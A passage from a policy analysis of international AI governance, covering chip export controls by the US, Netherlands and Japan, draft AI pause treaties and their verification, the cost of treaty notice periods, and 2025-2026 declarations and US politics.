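The same rule added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but mostly exempted buyers with American headquarters. Malaysia had tried to reassure Washington in July 2025 by requiring permits for re-exports of American AI chips. Within two years, a Malaysian data-centre company has faced a proposed cap, the cancellation of that cap and a new licence requirement that largely exempts its American competitors in Malaysia. The public can comment until January 2027, so the rule may change again. Pindyck's argument about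 investment applies to data centres because they are expensive, hard to sell and worth little without chips.

### Why The Hague and Tokyo did not loosen their limits

The Netherlands and Japan had been tightening their controls on chipmaking equipment, and neither relaxed them in 2025 in response to the American chip sales. The Dutch government began requiring export licenses for two older immersion lithography machines in September 2024 and added some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. Japan added more than ten chip-related items in May 2025. Both governments had announced the 2025 measures in January, well before the H20 reversal, so the measures cannot have been a reaction to it, but neither government withdrew them afterward.

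The Netherlands and Japan officially justified their controls on security grounds. The Dutch government said it wanted to keep Dutch technology out of foreign weapons, avoid long-term dependence on other countries and preserve the Netherlands' technological lead. Japan's trade minister said the rules were not aimed at any particular country and would help prevent military misuse. These reasons do not depend on what Nvidia is allowed to sell, and if anything they become stronger as Chinese chipmaking improves.

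The Dutch also wanted to make the decisions themselves. In October 2023 the United States had claimed authority over the two older immersion machines because they contained some American parts. When the Dutch government took over the licensing in September 2024, ASML began applying to it instead of to Washington. The change was therefore partly a way to regain control of an existing restriction, although it looks like a tightening.

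American pressure gives the Netherlands and Japan a further reason to keep their limits on chip equipment exports. In December 2024 the United States extended its rules to more foreign-made chip equipment but exempted both countries because they already had comparable limits. A country that repealed its limits could lose this exemption, and its companies might then need American licences. The threat works somewhat like secondary sanctions, except that a partner would lose control of its exports more than access to banks. China has applied pressure in the other direction by restricting exports of minerals that chipmakers and carmakers need, so partners that keep their limits may lose mineral supplies as well as orders.

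Washington loosened its limits on chips but kept its limits on chipmaking equipment, so the Dutch and Japanese never had to maintain the equipment controls alone. This record therefore doesn't prove that partners will keep an expensive commitment after the leader drops it. The episode is closer to 1982, when the United States was already selling grain to the Soviet Union again but asked Europe to give up the gas pipeline. European governments refused, partly because their companies had already signed contracts and begun work. In 2025, by contrast, the equipment controls were two years old, equipment makers had adapted to them, and Chinese orders were still high.

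Reporting rules and export limits therefore depend on the United States in different ways. The EU can keep its compute-reporting rule without American participation because the rule costs Europeans little and applies to anyone who wants to sell there. Such a rule becomes a burden only if Washington penalizes it, as Trump threatened to do in August 2025. Export limits are a burden because partners lose sales, and partners keep the limits partly because of American pressure. If the United States relaxed its equipment controls, it would remove both that pressure and its own example.

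The Netherlands and Japan would probably respond differently. ASML has no American competitor in lithography, so the Netherlands could keep its controls without ASML losing orders to an American company. Tokyo Electron competes directly with the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research, which would take its Chinese customers if the United States lifted its controls and Japan did not. Japan would therefore have the stronger commercial reason to follow the United States in lifting controls.

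## Pause agreements and calls for binding rules without the United States

No international agreement obliges a country to pause or limit AI development. Researchers have drafted treaties that would impose this obligation, while governments have signed a growing number of declarations without it. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). Less than four weeks before that deadline, governments have not agreed on any.

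A pause therefore raises Fearon's concern that states may never negotiate seriously because they expect any deal to fail. No partner has had to decide whether to keep a pause after an American reversal, so the evidence consists of the drafts, the declarations and estimates of what each government would lose.

### Three designs for a pause

The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation. MIRI expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would last until researchers had solved the main safety problems, which could take decades. Scher and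 colleagues concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws, and would have to approve and monitor smaller runs above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the ban would cover a training run of that size. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

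At the speeds used earlier to check compute reports, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use at first. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. After three years, the same cluster could do in about ten weeks what once took five years. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training much more efficient, and members would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers.

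An American reversal would disable much of this system. Surprise inspections need consensus on an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft guarantees both governments access to everything the agreement's technical staff learn, to support their own intelligence work. Smaller members would probably rely on those two for evidence, as European governments relied on American intelligence about Russian missiles under the INF Treaty.

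The draft has a procedure for orderly withdrawal, according to MIRI's *Summary*. But it also lets members sabotage or attack facilities that are building superintelligence, as a last resort, even if the state responsible isn't a member. A country that left would therefore still face this threat if it tried to build superintelligence. The threat might restrain most countries, but Canada and Japan seem very unlikely to carry it out against the United States.

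An older design, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), gives no country a special role. It drafts a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrows principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. To enforce the cap, governments would need to know where large numbers of chips are and how they are being used. The main reason to include every country, given in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), is that developers can usually escape a local ban by moving. But if such a treaty took effect without the United States, most leading developers could avoid it without moving.

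The third design assumes that neither superpower cooperates at first. Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, propose a coalition of middle powers, which are countries with some influence but no realistic chance of leading in AI. The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a non-member crossed agreed limits, members would escalate together from targeted sanctions and embargoes towards complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat dangerous AI research as an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

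This coalition could survive an American reversal because it would never depend on American support, but its members would have to accept the risk of American retaliation from the start. It would also need India or several other populous countries before it could begin, because rich countries other than the United States have only about a tenth of the world's people.

### The cost of waiting out a notice period

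Suppose a pause treaty let members leave on six months' notice, as the INF Treaty did. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. It reported in November 2026 that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If two countries start level and one stands still for t months while the other keeps up this pace, the second country's models can complete tasks 2^(t/3.6) times as long, or about 3.2 times as long after six months.

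The gap would be about 1.8-fold after three months (the notice period in New START), 3.2-fold after six months and about tenfold after twelve. In November, METR estimated that the best public models could do up to 27 hours of work. A member still bound for six more months would face models that could do about 86 hours of work, and after a year about 270 hours, or almost seven working weeks.

A partner suffers this loss only if someone else stops complying first. If the United States gave notice and kept its pause for the full six months, neither side would fall behind, and partners would have time to prepare. If it resumed training on the day it gave notice, a partner that kept pausing for its own six months would bear the full loss. The second possibility is realistic, since the United States skipped a mandatory emissions report before it gave notice to leave the UN climate convention.

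International law offers some protection, because a serious breach by one member can entitle the others to suspend their own obligations. How much they lost would then depend mainly on how quickly they detected the breach. A member that trained undetected for two months would be ahead by a factor of about 1.5. A treaty could also have a shorter notice period, but this would give partners less warning and make it easier for members to leave.

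METR's measure relies mostly on software tasks, and a model that succeeds half the time may be too unreliable for many uses. The measure also does not count how many copies of a model a country can run, or how much the model adds to the country's military strength or economy, so a tenfold increase in task length does not mean a tenfold advantage in any of these.

The calculation also assumes that the rival resumes at full speed. A country leaving a pause might first have to reassemble its research teams and reclaim chips from monitored sites. The trend comes from years when companies kept adding compute and trying new methods, and a pause would have interrupted both. A country that had stopped training could sometimes buy or download a rival's model. On the other hand, nobody knows how to value a lead in a technology that may soon speed up its own development. Under the original terms of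 the Paris Agreement, which could hold a member for four years, the formula gives a gap of about ten-thousandfold. Although this is not a believable forecast, it suggests that negotiators should not copy a climate treaty's notice period.

### What governments have signed

About 60 countries, including China, India and France, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at the Paris summit in February 2025. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Washington objected to heavy regulation, while the British government said the text gave too little practical clarity about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

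Talks continued at the UN. In July 2026, all its members met in Geneva for their first dedicated discussion of AI governance, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

The United States then used its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to argue against new institutions. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official set out this position before a ministerial meeting in North Carolina at the start of September. Canada had signalled that it would argue for more attention to public trust and safety. The ministers agreed on a statement that included "pro-innovation policy frameworks" among its subjects, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026).

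Three weeks later, leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the head of the European Commission asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, but did not ask anyone to pause. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which sets out their requests, also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models reach agreed levels of capability.

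By 22 September, 21 countries had signed the call for mandatory testing. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not. Canada and Germany, both G20 members, had endorsed the American-hosted statement and the call within the same month. The texts do not strictly contradict each other, but a government that expected either to bind it would probably have hesitated to endorse both.

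Britain, France and Japan did sign the next statement. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies that signed it on 9 November. The companies include three large American firms, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, whose own government did not sign. Developers promised to be able to shut down their models, including during training, and to support independent evaluation where appropriate. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which is one of the few promises an outsider could check.

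| Statement | Notable absences | What keeping it requires of a government |
|---|---|---|
| Paris summit, February 2025 | United States, Britain | Almost nothing |
| G20 ministers, September 2026 | None among the ministers who took part | Almost nothing |
| Call for control, September 2026 | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India | Diplomatic work, and possibly contributions to a new institution |
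| Paris declaration, November 2026 | United States, China, Germany, India | Staff time to publish test results and share incident reports |

None of these texts requires a government to give up exports, investment or technological position, and none sets a penalty. They show that many governments are willing to disagree publicly with Washington, but little about what those governments would sacrifice. Stopping a training run, refusing permission for a profitable data centre or keeping an untested model off the market would be a sacrifice. The nearest thing to a compulsory pause in 2026 came from the United States, whose June licence order led Anthropic to withdraw two models for everyone. That order restricted access to existing models but did not restrict the development of new ones.

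Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed on 30 November that it cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law, so Britain would start with the less demanding step. The G20 works by consensus and cannot compel its members, so the United States could weaken the compact without leaving the group.

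American officials still run the G20 until then. By July they had cut back its agenda and saw the leaders' summit in Miami mainly as a setting for a Trump-Xi meeting, according to sources cited in Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026). The leaders meet on 14 and 15 December, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026). On 4 December, a Russian ambassador said that negotiators still disagreed about some sections of the draft declaration (RIA Novosti, *При обсуждении декларации G20 есть разногласия, отметили в МИД*, 2026). Until the leaders publish a text, the September statement is the best guide to what they might agree on about AI.

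### Trump, Xi and the American case against global rules

China's public position is closer to Europe's than to Washington's. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts President Xi's position with President Trump's call in September to leave AI "exactly where it is". By early October, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). When the two met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi said that AI should remain under human control (Euronews, *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation*, 2026).

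Xi's statements, like anyone else's, are weak evidence of commitment. China is some months behind the United States in AI, so it would gain from any rule that slowed the United States more than China. Asking China to let foreign inspectors into its data centres would test its commitment, but the United States has not done so.

The United States has reasons to oppose a pause beyond protecting its companies. It would bear most of the burden, since it produced more than half of the notable models released in 2025, while the countries that signed the September call produced a handful at most. Scher and colleagues, who want a pause, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An American president who accepted limits that China could evade would be taking a serious risk with the country's security.

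Global rules can also become outdated faster than treaty members can amend them, a risk already visible in training-compute thresholds. The Commerce Department's claim that flexible rules encourage growth is plausible too, but no study has measured what testing or reporting requirements cost the economy.

These arguments are much stronger against a pause than against creating any new institution. A small international body that compared test results, collected incident reports and developed ways to monitor chips would hardly slow American developers. It would also give governments the means to check compliance with a limit if they later wanted one. By opposing such bodies now, Washington makes it harder for a future president to obtain an agreement that China could not evade.

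*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes deterrence between the great powers as an alternative to both a pause and an unrestrained race. It expresses doubt that all of them would stand down voluntarily when a model crossed a danger threshold. States would also keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue actors, and build up their own industries. This plan depends less on trust, so a change in American policy might damage it less. But smaller countries would have little say, and a mistaken act of sabotage between nuclear powers could be worse than a broken treaty. *The Manhattan Trap* gives a more hopeful view of a control regime that includes China.

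### The companies' accord and the next Congress

The leaders of some companies that a pause would restrain, including Anthropic and OpenAI, proposed a slowdown in mid-September 2026 (Atlantic Council, *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity*, 2026). At the end of the month, after a meeting at the White House, the leaders of six large American technology companies signed a "morally binding" accord to "self-police", according to Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026).

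A moral obligation is not enforced by inspections or fines. Each company may want the whole industry to slow down, but it would lose customers, staff and investors if it slowed down alone. Companies that agreed among themselves to delay products might also break competition law. A legal limit would solve both problems, whereas the accord leaves each company to trust the others. The accord still has some value as information, because companies that have publicly called the pace dangerous will find it harder to argue later that no limit is needed.

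The accord could also help companies avoid a stricter law, which Congress might now write. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. In November, Casar named a narrower priority for the next Congress, a ban on AI that builds better AI. The public may be receptive, since polling cited by *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* found that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and controllable.

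Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take control in January 2027, when they will be able to hold hearings, demand documents and attach conditions to spending. But they would need President Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to pass the full ban, and most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. Before the next president takes office in January 2029, a narrow rule on incident reports or outside testing is much more likely than a pause.

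A partner that paused now and waited about 25 months for a sympathetic president would fall more than a hundredfold behind on METR's measure if AI progress continued at its current pace. A testing institute that waited as long would spend two years' budget and lose some expertise.

If Congress did pass a ban, the United States would itself need partners. American companies already own large data centres abroad, and some would try to continue their research in any country that let them. Governments that host those data centres could profit by allowing the research, or they could make the American ban effective by passing a similar one. They would have good reason to ask for something in return for a ban, such as a promise that would survive the next American election. Without that promise, a country could turn away investment to support an American ban in 2027, only for the same companies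 to resume work in the United States after another reversal.

### Whether smaller states could pause alone

Smaller states could easily keep a pause going among themselves because most of them have almost no frontier training to stop. Moldova or Iceland could ban it without losing any projects. France, Canada and Germany would lose more, since each has companies that develop advanced models. But even together, these countries have too little compute for their pause to slow frontier development much.

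They would have to make the superpowers slow down too, and their best means of doing so is the chip supply chain. It depends on Dutch and Japanese equipment, Taiwan's factories, and South Korea, which makes most of the fast memory that AI chips need. If all four countries cut off supplies, the world's stock of AI compute would almost stop growing, instead of multiplying by 3.3 each year. This could slow progress considerably but not stop it. If better methods kept reducing the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year, effective compute would still triple annually, compared with growing about tenfold without the cutoff.

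The obstacle is getting the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to act. Of these, the Netherlands signed both the September call and the Paris declaration, Japan signed only the declaration, and South Korea and Taiwan signed neither. The last three depend on the United States for part of their defence. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in California, so Washington could respond to a Dutch embargo by blocking exports of those light sources. The first 20 countries to sign the September call have roughly 15% of the world's GDP and 6% of its population, too little of either to activate the middle-power agreement.

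American retaliation could also reach ordinary users. In August the Dutch state secretary for economic affairs, Aerdts (2026), confirmed to parliament that Europeans had no say in the June order that cut off Anthropic's models and no right to appeal it. The United States could use the same power to punish a coalition, although it did not intend the June order as punishment. It could also offer individual members an exemption if they left, much as the Soviet Union drew Argentina away from the grain embargo by paying more for its grain.

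In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that no American government would let another country dictate its AI policy. Leicht credits the Conjecture and ControlAI plan with being honest that coercion would require steps such as threatening to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. Leicht's objection is persuasive as long as American leaders regard the danger from AI as speculative. A serious accident could change their view, but they might then want a pause for their own reasons, and the coalition's threats would matter less.

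Other researchers suggest less confrontational strategies. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes a middle power committing itself to a single superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. Such a country would gain a lot while the arrangement lasted, but would have few alternatives if the superpower changed its policy. Forethought, a research organisation, recommends that middle powers build factories, robots, energy supplies and chip plants, which would be valuable to whoever led in AI. These assets might give them enough bargaining power to be consulted about a pause, though probably not enough to impose one.

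Smaller states could also prepare for a pause without starting it. Scher and colleagues propose reaching their full agreement in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building. A group of countries could test chip-monitoring devices in their own data centres, train inspectors and agree on how to classify dangerous incidents. Most of the cost would come from building the system, so members would have reason to maintain it while the United States stayed out. Because they would not yet have paused development, they would not fall further behind a rival while they waited. If the United States later changed its position, having the system ready would also let countries reach an agreement that inspectors could verify sooner.
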